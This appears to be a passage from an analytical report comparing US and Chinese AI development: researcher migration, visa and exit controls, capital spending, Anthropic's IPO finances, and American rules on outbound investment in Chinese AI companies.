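The best evidence on whether established researchers leave comes from following the same people over time. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) tracked the 100 researchers in MacroPolo's NeurIPS 2019 sample who had a first degree from China and were then at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

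Because the study covers only 100 people, the true share who went to China could plausibly be between about 5 and 18 per cent. Sheehan and Zhuang published it in December 2025, so it also misses the most recent departures, whereas the recruiters' count runs to April 2026.

These results are compatible because they cover different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people who were already in America, whereas China's retention rate also includes the many who never applied to go abroad. In 2019, 56 per cent of NeurIPS authors with a Chinese first degree were studying or working at American institutions. If 13 in every 100 of them had since left and nothing else had changed, the share would have fallen to about 49 per cent. By 2025 it was about a quarter. Most of the fall therefore came from newer researchers, who were far more numerous and more often stayed in China.

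The recruiters' count is also consistent with this. Ma and Yang's figures imply that about 3,700 NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees were working in the US in 2025, and The Economist's imply about 2,900. Thirty departures a year would be around 1 per cent of either number, slightly below the annual rate of about 1.7 per cent implied by ten returns per hundred over six years. Recruiters' business could multiply even if the great majority of Chinese researchers in America stayed there.

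The US has kept most of its Chinese researchers, but a few who left helped to build its strongest foreign competitors. One of the ten returnees, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot in 2023, and by spring 2026 the company had the highest-scoring Chinese model in Epoch AI's index. Of the other nine, one also founded a start-up, two took leadership posts in large technology companies and five became professors at leading Chinese universities.

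### Pay and promotion

Chinese companies can now compete with American ones on pay. Damien Ma said that pay had come fairly close to Silicon Valley levels, according to InfoCom. Allen Sun, a headhunter in Beijing, told Mint that some clients let him promise salaries that match or exceed what a candidate earns in California. Living costs are lower in China, so an equal salary buys more there.

American companies pay top people far more than Chinese companies do. The highest annual packages reported in China are around 20 million yuan ($2.8 million), while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg offered packages worth $100 million in 2025. Mint found that American companies generally still offer much higher pay and shorter hours. China's advantage is probably greatest in recruiting people who are good enough to attract several offers but not famous enough to start a bidding war. A postdoctoral researcher in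 Singapore told Lianhe Zaobao, a Chinese-language newspaper, that leading Chinese technology firms were offering 2 million to 3 million yuan a year (roughly $280,000 to $420,000) for jobs managing technical teams.

The Chinese state also offers money. In 2008 it launched the Thousand Talents Plan to recruit scientists from overseas, and local governments followed with their own schemes, as RIETI's *China in Transition* describes. A newer programme, the Qiming Plan, offers salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. Shenzhen advertises tax breaks and more than $700,000 in subsidies for qualified returnees, and Shanghai's Pudong district offers up to about $14.7 million in project funding. These programmes cannot fully explain the recent change, because only 12 per cent of foreign-trained Chinese authors had returned by 2019, eleven years after the Thousand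 Talents Plan began.

Promotion seems to matter more to senior people. Wu and Yao took charge of AI research at two of China's largest companies, and some returnees told Mint that being Chinese had made it harder to reach leadership posts in the US. Zhu Songchun returned in 2020, after 28 years in America, to found a research institute in Beijing. He told a friend that China had given him resources he could never have had in the US. These accounts come from people who left, and those who stayed might give different ones. Of Sheehan and Zhuang's 87 stayers, 40 are professors at American universities, and the proportion of professors among the ten returnees is almost the same.

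The growth of Chinese AI companies is the best-supported of the attractions, because it fits both the timing and the people affected. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that five or ten years ago, researchers who wanted to work on the most advanced models had few places to do so in China. DeepSeek, Moonshot and the large internet companies changed that. Pan Zizheng, who finished his doctorate in 2023, turned down Nvidia for DeepSeek, then a little-known start-up. Young returnees told The Economist that competition was fierce and hours were long, but that good jobs, interesting work and being near their families outweighed these drawbacks.

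This attraction has limits. A recruiter quoted in *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* estimates that only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford to spend heavily on pretraining. If chip controls reduce that number further, Chinese researchers who want to train very large models will have more reason to look for work abroad.

### American visa rules

The US has restricted visas for some Chinese researchers since June 2020, when a presidential proclamation suspended entry for certain graduate students and researchers. It applied to those with ties to institutions that Washington links to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian bodies and the armed forces. InfoCom described these limits as continuing in October 2026. The Carnegie Endowment study gives the limits and job growth in China as the two likely reasons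 why more researchers stay there.

The timing fits, but the pandemic began in the same year. The US barred most travellers from China in February 2020, and China closed its borders in March. In late 2025, daily flights between the two countries were still below 30 per cent of their earlier level, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. No study cited here separates the effects of the visa rules, the pandemic and better jobs at home from one another.

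The rules also discourage people they do not formally exclude. Chinese students have waited months for visa renewals without knowing whether they could finish their degrees, and researchers told the New York Times that they avoided leaving the US in case officials would not let them back in. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 per cent said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students in 2025, most of them Chinese, after members of Congress asked it to document its researchers' links with institutions in China.

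In September 2025 the Trump administration imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for 12 months, on new applications for the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled foreign workers. In May 2026 Mint described the fee as part of current policy and said the administration was also proposing higher wage requirements. A large laboratory can afford the fee for a researcher it badly wants, but a start-up or university may not be able to.

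The H-1B fee came too late to explain the rise in returns between 2019 and 2025, because researchers submitted their NeurIPS 2025 papers before it existed. It might have contributed to the departures that recruiters counted up to April 2026, but its direct effect on those is doubtful, since many senior researchers already have permanent residence and do not need an H-1B. The fee is more likely to affect the next generation of researchers.

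### China's visa and exit controls

China has made it easier for foreign scientists to enter the country, while making it harder for some of its own scientists to leave. Its K visa for scientists took effect in October 2025, and the government offers foreign researchers generous grants. The Straits Times reported a year later that China was still struggling to recruit them. The visa came too late to have much effect on the NeurIPS figures for 2025, in which nearly all the authors working in China had also studied there. It doesn't help returnees who are still Chinese citizens, because they don't need a visa.

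China's controls on AI experts leaving the country began informally. Since early 2025, Chinese authorities have advised leading AI experts not to visit the US, on the grounds that they might reveal sensitive information, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Business Times. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported restrictions on foreign travel by top AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) attributes such measures to fears that Western companies would poach AI staff.

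China then wrote part of this policy into law with State Council Order No. 841, which was issued on 22 July 2026 and took effect on 15 September. Under Article 4, the Ministry of Commerce and other central authorities can stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if that person has broken rules on exporting goods or technology and may thereby endanger China's industrial or technological security. A person's occupation or employer is not enough to justify an exit ban, according to Mondaq's *In-Depth Analysis Of State Council Order No. 841* (2026).

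Press reports have not made clear how long these exit bans last. According to the Los Angeles Times' *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (2026), the order sets bans of six months to three years for people who commit offences abroad that endanger national security. It gives no maximum for bans based on export controls, and the government had issued no detailed guidance when a law firm analysed the order in the National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans*. An engineer banned on export-control grounds might not know when the ban will end.

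The engineer might not learn of the ban until they reach the airport, because officials do not have to notify someone if doing so could harm national security or a criminal investigation. Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, warned in ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026) that officials define national security so broadly that people could easily face a ban without even the basic protections in the rules. China's internet regulator responded to public concern by saying the rules target illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travel.

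As written, the order is narrower than the informal restrictions because it requires a violation, whereas the reported travel limits at Alibaba and DeepSeek seem to apply to people because of what they know. For most AI specialists, an employer that refuses permission to travel is probably a more immediate obstacle than Article 4.

MiroMind, an AI company backed by the Chinese entrepreneur Chen Tianqiao, had arranged work visas in Japan and Singapore for some of its Chinese researchers so that they could use computing power there. Regulators warned the company in March 2026, soon after the authorities reportedly barred the heads of the start-up Manus from leaving China. Chen has since separated MiroMind's Chinese and foreign operations, banned code sharing between them and reduced the movement of staff.

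### What researchers take with them

Researchers who change employers cannot lawfully take code or confidential documents with them, but much of their value comes from experience. Someone who has trained a frontier model knows which methods failed, which problems appear only at large scale and which results to trust. A rival that hires this person can avoid months of expensive experiments.

No one has measured this effect for AI companies, but there is evidence from other sciences. In a 2026 working paper summarised by Stanford SCCEI, Ru and colleagues studied more than 600,000 papers in leading chemistry, physics and life science journals. They looked at scientists in China who already had foreign co-authors and then worked with a returnee for the first time. The quality of these scientists' work, measured by citations, rose by about 8 per cent in that year and about 15 per cent three years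 later. Because they already had international contacts, the gain probably came from something specific to returnees, such as specialised skills or knowledge of how top journals work.

Those percentages may not hold for AI, because the gains were concentrated in chemistry and physics and were weak or absent in the life sciences, and because AI companies keep more of their methods secret than academic chemists do. That secrecy could make a returnee more valuable, since a rival cannot learn the same things from published papers. Tencent provides some evidence of a returnee's value. It said that work on its Hunyuan models picked up noticeably after Yao arrived, though a company has good reason to praise an expensive new recruit.

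Knowledge also reaches the US. The 87 researchers who stayed had studied in China as undergraduates, and 41 of them now work for American companies. Meta has recently hired AI engineers from Alibaba. The US can benefit even when a researcher leaves, because Moonshot publishes the weights of its models and many American start-ups now build on them. *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues more generally that when scientists return to China, the loss to the US is less clear-cut than people usually assume.

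Both governments have a reason to restrict movement. American officials worry that their universities train people who will later strengthen a rival, and Chinese officials worry that foreign companies will buy expertise that China has paid to develop. But restrictions can also hurt the country that imposes them. American visa limits keep out students who would probably have stayed for decades, as most of their predecessors did. Chinese exit controls make returning riskier, because a researcher who goes home for a good job may find it hard to leave again. In an article carried by The Business Times, Ma argued that incentives keep talent better than coercion does. The exit rules are too new to show whether he is right. If he is, the first sign would be fewer senior researchers willing to return.

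## How much money does each side have?

American AI companies have far more money than Chinese ones. In 2025, private investors put 23 times as much into AI companies in the US as in China. In the third quarter of 2026, four American technology companies spent almost 11 times as much on data centres and other long-lived assets as Alibaba and Tencent combined. The Chinese government probably puts more into AI than the American government does, but nobody has a reliable figure.

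Totals for investment, revenue and capital expenditure overlap, so adding them would count some money several times. When an investor buys shares in Anthropic, Anthropic can use the money to rent computers from Google, which can then spend the rent on a new data centre. The same dollar is counted as private investment, Google's revenue and Google's capital expenditure.

### Private investment

Private investment is the money that venture capital funds and other investors put into companies whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* puts 2025 private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in the US and $12.4 billion in China.

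This comparison overstates China's disadvantage. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi can pay for AI with profits from other businesses, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, so much of their spending isn't counted as private investment. Google and Meta also fund their own AI work, but the US has independent developers that raise enormous sums from investors. Anthropic alone had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. That is 11 times what private investors put into all Chinese AI companies in 2025. State funds, which matter more in China, further complicate the comparison, according to ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap*.

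### Capital expenditure

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. It is a better guide than private investment to the computing power each side is buying, because it includes what large companies spend from their own funds.

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta. The total was at least $640 billion in January and $720 billion to $740 billion by October, with Amazon highest at $220 billion. The range had been slightly higher in July, but Microsoft then cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering data-centre capacity, not because it was short of money.

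Chinese plans are much smaller. In 2025 Alibaba announced that it would spend more than 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years. That is about $57 billion at the November 2026 exchange rate of 6.705 yuan to the dollar. Amazon plans to spend nearly four times as much in one year. But Alibaba is spending faster than it announced. It spent over 118 billion yuan in the two quarters to September 2026 (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). At that pace, it would spend 380 billion yuan in about 19 months.

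Tencent's spending has risen even more steeply. It spent 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, more than the 79 billion it spent in all of 2025, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*.

In the July to September quarter, Alibaba and Tencent together spent 131.9 billion yuan, according to 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI* (2026). That is $19.7 billion at 6.705 yuan to the dollar. Fitzgerald puts the four American companies' spending in the same quarter at over $210 billion, or 10.7 times as much.

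The most important omission is ByteDance, which is privately held and does not publish quarterly accounts. Even if it spent as much as Alibaba and Tencent combined, the American companies would still outspend the Chinese ones by more than five to one. The American total also excludes what OpenAI, xAI and Oracle spend on their own data centres. Both totals include spending that has little to do with AI, such as spending on Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud storage.

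Buildings and labour cost less in China, but chips are often more expensive or harder to get. Suppose, for illustration, that chips make up two-thirds of the cost of an American data centre and that everything else costs half as much in China. A dollar would then buy 1.2 times as much computing power in China, and the American lead would shrink from 10.7 times to about 9 times. If Chinese companies also had to pay 50 per cent more for equivalent chips, the lead would grow to about 12.5 times. The effect of plausible price differences is therefore much smaller than the gap itself. Cheap electricity also helps Chinese companies, but it is a running cost, so it is not part of capex.

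Rising prices account for some of the growth in Chinese spending. Alibaba's capital expenditure was 60 per cent higher than a year earlier, and the reasons the company gave included more expensive chip components, extra processors for AI agents and the timing of its purchases, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026).

Chinese companies may also spend less because they cannot get the chips they want. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors in November that changes in global computing policy might lead the company to lower its long-term targets for computing capacity and total investment. Such a cut would reflect chip supply more than Alibaba's finances. Wu also linked the new export controls to slower expected growth in the cloud business, which he forecast at 30 to 45 per cent next year, compared with 53 per cent in the latest quarter.

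The Chinese companies are spending about as much of their income as the American ones. In the table, free cash flow is the cash left after running costs and capex. Alphabet's capex is an estimate based on City News Service's figure of roughly 40 per cent of revenue.

| July–September 2026 | Revenue | Capex | Capex as share of revenue | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $127.6bn | about $51bn | about 40% | −$9.1bn |
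| Tencent | $30.9bn | $12.1bn | 39% | −$10.3bn |
| Alibaba | $40.5bn | $7.5bn | 19% | −$5.1bn |

Tencent ran a larger cash deficit than Alphabet on one-fourth of the revenue, partly because Tencent paid for computing power in advance. Alphabet can cover a deficit more easily. It borrowed $28.7 billion and sold $12.4 billion of new shares in that quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*. Alibaba launched a $10 billion share sale in August to pay for computing infrastructure, and Wu does not expect positive cash flow until the second half of 2028.

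The best models on each side are only three to seven months apart, despite an elevenfold difference in spending. One reason is that data centres mostly serve customers, so a company with more customers needs more data centres whether or not its models are better. Followers can also save money by learning from published methods and, where nobody stops them, by distilling the leaders' models. Capital spending is a better guide to how widely a country's companies can sell AI than to how good their best model is.

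### Revenue

Anthropic's finances are the best documented of any frontier developer's, because it had to disclose them before its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Its revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Its revenue for all of 2025 was $4.59 billion.

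News reports often give a run rate instead, which scales up a company's most recent sales to a full year. Anthropic's was $81 billion at the end of October, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. A run rate assumes customers keep spending at the same pace, so it is not comparable with a year's actual revenue. OpenAI has not gone public, so outsiders have only its statements and reports from unnamed sources, with no filing to check them against.

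Anthropic also reported a net loss of about $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. The filing attributes the first-half loss mainly to accounting, although Business Today blamed the cost of computing power for most of it. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that investors can exchange for shares, and the value of what it owed them rose with the company's value. Its operating result, which excludes this increase, was a $567 million loss in the third quarter after a $974 million profit in the second.

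Alibaba is the closest Chinese comparison to Anthropic. Its cloud business sold 17.9 billion yuan ($2.7 billion) of AI-related products in the third quarter, and its model laboratory and apps brought in another 4.4 billion yuan ($660 million). Anthropic's revenue was five times the two combined. The difference in revenue from models is probably larger, because Alibaba's cloud figure includes computing power that it rents to other AI companies.

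Alibaba's laboratory and apps lost 10.5 billion yuan, more than twice their revenue. Alibaba attributed the loss to greater investment in AI and the cost of running its Qwen app. Unlike most internet services, an AI model uses significant computing power every time it answers, so a free app can lose more money as it gains users.

### State money

China's government supports AI partly through guidance funds, which are meant to draw other investors' money into industries the government wants to develop. A ministry or local government commits some of the money, and a management company tries to raise the rest, usually from state-owned companies, banks and private investors. The fund then buys stakes in companies, directly or through smaller funds.

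The announced size of a guidance fund is a target for the total raised from all sources. The managers may never raise the full amount, and they invest what they do raise over many years. Most funds cover several industries. When a national fund invests in a local one, adding their sizes together can count the same money twice.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 4 Economy* (2026) lists a $138 billion Chinese state fund among the main events of 2025. Officials announcing the fund expected it to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan over 20 years, including money from local governments and private investors. They expected it to back quantum technology and hydrogen storage as well as AI. Spread evenly, that is about $7 billion a year for all these fields, a little over half of Tencent's capital expenditure in one quarter.

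A much larger but harder-to-trace estimate is that China channelled $912 billion through guidance funds between 2000 and 2023. Machine Herald (2026), a website with articles written by an AI model, attributes it to Stanford HAI. If that is right, the funds averaged $38 billion a year across all industries. Even if all $38 billion were added to China's private AI investment for 2025, the US total would still be nearly six times as large. The funds may have invested more than the average in recent years, but only part of that money went to AI.

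The American government committed about $20.4 billion to AI-related contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, or about $1.7 billion a year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 8 Policy and Governance* (2026). In January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX announced a much larger private venture, Stargate, at the White House. They plan to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion in American data centres by 2029, but the range is so wide that it should be treated as cautiously as a Chinese guidance fund's target.

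### Stock listings in Hong Kong and New York

Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese model developer, both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. By late November their shares had fallen to about a tenth of their highest prices, according to City News Service. Investors who bought at the offer price may have lost far less than 90 per cent, or nothing, because the shares rose before they fell. The fall matters to the companies mainly if they need more money, since they would have to sell about ten times as many new shares as at the peak to raise the same amount.

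Alibaba's shares had fallen by about 40 per cent over the year, partly because of weak consumer demand in China. The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth* reports that Alibaba's chip-design unit, T-Head, filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing in November.

Anthropic raised far more. In November it sold shares to the public at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). The public sale raised a record $81.3 billion. A private sale alongside it raised another $26 billion from buyers including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, which also supply Anthropic with chips or computing power. The shares rose on their first day but fell below $83 within days.

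### Can investors make a developer hurry?

Financial pressure can speed up a release if a developer must keep growing to satisfy its investors and pay its bills, and needs better models to grow. Each extra month of safety testing would then cost the developer money. There is good evidence that bills and impatient investors put pressure on developers, some evidence that new models increase revenue, and very little evidence that developers shorten their testing as a result.

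Anthropic warns in its prospectus that slower growth than expected could leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Its customers pay largely for what they use, but many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. Its purchase commitments and leases total about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. More than $70 billion is due within 12 months and more than $450 billion by 2030, so payments will average over $100 billion a year in the later part of that period. That exceeds Anthropic's October run rate of $81 billion, so it must either grow or keep raising money.

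Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and the November share sales brought in roughly $105 billion more. That money would cover the first year's computing commitments three times over without any revenue. A few extra weeks of testing would therefore not threaten the company's survival, though they might hurt its share price.

Investors react quickly to disappointing figures. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that some cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week of seeing some of its finances. Alphabet's shares fell about 11 per cent in after-hours trading when it reported lower profits and a second quarter of negative cash flow. Alphabet's investors seemed to want it to spend less, which could slow development.

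It is less certain that a late or weak model costs a developer much revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 145 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and 47 per cent in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to OpenAI's impressive GPT-6 Astra. That is reasonable, but growth also tends to slow as a company gets bigger, and demand may dip in the summer.

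The final step, from financial pressure to shorter testing, is also an inference. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and financial pressure could influence these decisions without anyone noticing. It also warns that new models may arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, but it attributes this to AI speeding up its research, not to impatient investors. David Hsu of the Wharton School did draw the connection in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, saying that Anthropic wanted investors to pay for a race towards more autonomous AI even though it admitted that safety work might not keep up.

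Ordinary shareholders have little formal power to make Anthropic hurry. Its founders will control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public interest against shareholders' returns. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less for this reason. The founders still have a strong interest in the share price, since each keeps a stake worth more than $18 billion. Safety can also protect that stake, because a serious accident would damage the company's brand and business.

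Data centres put more pressure on the developers that rent them than on the companies that own them. Wu said that Alibaba expects to recover its investment in AI computing within three years. That requires keeping the machines busy, but customers can do so by running older models or other companies' models. A developer that has promised to pay for computing has fewer options. Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. Those contracts transfer much of the risk of an unpopular or delayed model from the cloud companies to Anthropic.

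The pressure on Z.ai and MiniMax could come from the need to revive their share prices before raising more money. An impressive new model might help, but no evidence cited here shows that either has released one early for that reason.

OpenAI may have put safety before financing. It had planned to go public in late 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had delayed the listing to deal with safety concerns, Business Today reports. Other companies were postponing their listings at the same time because of volatile markets, so safety may not have been the only reason.

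## How does capital cross between the two countries, and what stops it?

American investors helped finance Chinese technology companies for about two decades, but both governments now restrict that money. The US bans some investments in Chinese AI companies and makes investors report others. In October 2026 the US Treasury proposed banning nearly all investments in these companies, with exceptions that include purchases of listed shares. China reportedly told several leading developers in April 2026 to refuse American money unless the government approved it.

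These restrictions matter most to start-ups that depend on private investors, such as Moonshot and StepFun. They matter less to Alibaba and Tencent, which can spend their own profits and whose listed shares Americans may still buy under the investment rule.

### Two decades of American money

Much of the American money reached China through venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies in the hope of selling at a profit. Pension funds and university endowments joined these funds as limited partners, supplying cash while the funds' managers chose the companies. A Reuters report in The Indian Express names Sequoia Capital and Benchmark among the American venture firms that invested in China. It describes American pension funds and endowments as major backers of the China-focused funds that helped internet platforms, electric vehicles and AI grow.

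CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that 167 American investors, including the investment arms of Intel and Qualcomm, took part in 401 investments in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021, the South China Morning Post reported. Those deals made up about 17 per cent of all investments in such companies and were worth $40.2 billion, or 37 per cent of everything the companies raised.

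The $40.2 billion is the full value of every deal with at least one American investor, including money from other investors. CSET could not tell how much each investor had paid. If an American fund put $5 million into a $100 million round, the whole $100 million counts. Deals with American investors averaged about $100 million, compared with less than $40 million for deals without them. A bigger round usually has more investors, so it is more likely to include an American whether or not Americans prefer big rounds.

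The US Treasury studied deals from 2021 to 2023 and estimated that its draft rule on outbound investment would have affected about 60 investors and 106 deals a year, including deals in AI, chips and quantum technology, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Treasury Department Issues Proposed Rule To Limit Certain Outbound Investments* (2024). After the rule took effect in January 2025, investors reported about 100 deals in 21 months, or about 57 a year, according to US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026).

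The drop from 106 to 57 is consistent with a decline in American investment, but it does not prove that investment halved or show how much of any decline the rule caused. The higher figure includes deals that the rule now bans, which investors have no reason to report. Some investors may also have failed to report deals, and others may have lost interest in China before the rule existed.

### Chinese money in American companies

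The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies, may review foreign investments in American companies for risks to national security. It mainly looks at mergers and acquisitions that could give a foreigner control of an American business. A 2018 law strengthened its powers over investments in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). A frontier developer has both advanced technology and a great deal of personal data, so a Chinese company could hardly buy a large stake in one without a review.

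CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so it is hard to know how much Chinese money it has kept out of American AI companies. The loss to American developers is probably small, because they have plenty of other investors.

The Treasury may make CFIUS reviews easier for some foreign investors. In February 2026 it published a *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program*, in which it also asked how to streamline the review process. Chinese investors are unlikely to benefit much while the US government treats China's government as a security threat.

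### How the American rule works

Members of Congress also wanted to control money leaving the United States when they wrote the 2018 law. Business groups objected, and Congress tightened export controls instead. President Biden introduced the first general controls on outgoing investment by executive order on 9 August 2023. His order covered chips, quantum technology and AI, and named China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as the only "country of concern". The Treasury's detailed regulations, often called the outbound investment rule, took effect on 2 January 2025.

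The rule has no approval process like that of CFIUS, which examines deals one at a time. Investors sending money abroad have to decide for themselves whether the rule bans a deal, requires a report or does not apply. They must make reasonable enquiries, and they can be held liable if they miss facts that such enquiries would have revealed.

The US outbound investment rule covers American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, companies organised under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States, according to Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026). Americans also have duties concerning deals by foreign companies and funds they control.

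The investor then checks whether the company receiving the money counts as Chinese. It does if it is organised or headquartered in China, does most of its business there, or is at least half owned by Chinese persons in total. A company registered in Singapore can therefore fall under the rule.

Whether the rule applies also depends on the kind of deal. It covers buying shares, making loans that can convert into shares, entering joint ventures and building new operations in China. An American who invests in a foreign fund may also need to comply if the fund is likely to invest in the restricted technologies. The rule exempts publicly traded securities, as well as limited partners who put no more than $2 million into a fund or whose contracts include certain promises about how the fund will use their money.

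Finally, the investor has to find out what the company makes. The rule bans investment in a company that develops AI intended for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance. According to Pillsbury, it also bans investment in a company that trains any model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or 10²⁴ if the model trains mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

Investments in less powerful systems may still have to be reported. Pillsbury explains that the requirement applies at a threshold of 10²³ operations, and also if the company intends its AI for cybersecurity, digital forensics or controlling robots. An investor can go ahead with such a deal but must notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing it.

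The ban threshold, 10²⁵ operations, is 100 times the reporting threshold, 10²³. On the assumptions used earlier for Moonshot, 750 Nvidia H100 chips would reach the reporting threshold in about four days and the ban threshold in a little over a year. Epoch estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 58 per cent of the computation that would trigger the ban. If Epoch is right, and Moonshot had no larger model and no military or surveillance purpose, an American fund could have invested in one of China's best developers as long as it reported the investment. Moonshot may have crossed the ban threshold with a later model.

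### The COINS Act and the October proposal

Until December 2025 the rule rested on an executive order, which a president can revoke. On 18 December Congress put it into law with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, part of the annual defence bill. The act lasts seven years. It adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to the countries of concern and extends the list of technologies to hypersonic systems and more kinds of high-performance computing. It also lets the government impose sanctions on certain companies with ties to China.

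The act left much of the detail to the Treasury. In January 2026 the law firm Skadden did not expect the first additions to the list of technologies to affect American investment much, because other rules already limited investment in China's defence industry (*US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified*, 2026). The bigger change came when the Treasury used its discretion over AI.

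On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed regulations to carry out the act. They have no legal force yet, and the Treasury is inviting comments until 7 December 2026. The act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027, and the 2025 rule applies until the new one takes effect, according to A&O Shearman's *Treasury Proposes Significant Expansion Of U.S. Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026).

The proposal would drop the computing thresholds and ban covered investments in any Chinese company that develops an AI system, whatever its size or purpose. A start-up with a small model for sorting invoices would face the same ban as Moonshot. The proposal calls AI "super intelligence" because a presidential order of September 2026 required agencies to use that term.

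| What the Chinese company does | Rule in force since January 2025 | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Develops AI intended for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance | Ban | Ban |
| Trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations | Ban | Ban |
| Trains a model with 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations, for ordinary uses | Report | Ban |
| Develops a smaller AI system to control robots | Report | Ban |
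| Develops a smaller AI system for most other civilian uses | No restriction | Ban |
| Uses an off-the-shelf model only for internal, non-commercial purposes | No restriction | No restriction |

The ban would also cover companies that have never trained a model. A company that builds a commercial product on someone else's model would count as a developer if it "enhances or extends the capability" of that model, according to Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026). The definition includes self-driving cars, drones and many kinds of robot. Holland & Knight expect it to apply to most companies in China that sell products with AI.

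The Treasury gives two reasons for abandoning the thresholds: no single measure now separates advanced models from the rest, and it has become harder to tell what people will use a system for. Both objections are sound. Better training methods let developers get more ability from the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold misses increasingly powerful models. But neither reason explains why a weak model for a harmless purpose should fall under a complete ban. The Treasury has asked for alternatives, so the final rule may be narrower.

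Some exceptions would survive, including one that lets Americans buy listed shares if they get no unusual powers over the company, such as a board seat. Companies listed in Hong Kong, such as Z.ai and MiniMax, would therefore keep access to American money that a private company such as Moonshot would lose.

A new exception for investments of up to $50,000 would be much less useful. An Associated Press report carried by KSAT, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026), describes it as applying to the whole rule. But Holland & Knight and The National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) both describe it as covering only deals that investors must report but may still make, so it would not help anyone investing in an AI developer.

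### A $200,000 fine for a missing form

On 7 October 2026 the Treasury announced its first penalty under the programme, a $200,000 fine for Amidi, the parent company of the Silicon Valley start-up investor Plug and Play. In April 2025 a Chinese fund that Amidi controlled had put $92,500 into Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. The investment was legal, but the fund had not filed the required notification with the Treasury.

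The Treasury found the deal through its own monitoring, so investors cannot assume that small deals through foreign funds will go unnoticed. But one case is little evidence of how many others it has missed. Under the proposal, civil penalties could reach the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the deal. The Treasury could also force an investor to sell a banned stake. A forced sale may worry a large venture fund more than a fine, because it could wipe out the value of a successful investment.

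### China's approval requirement

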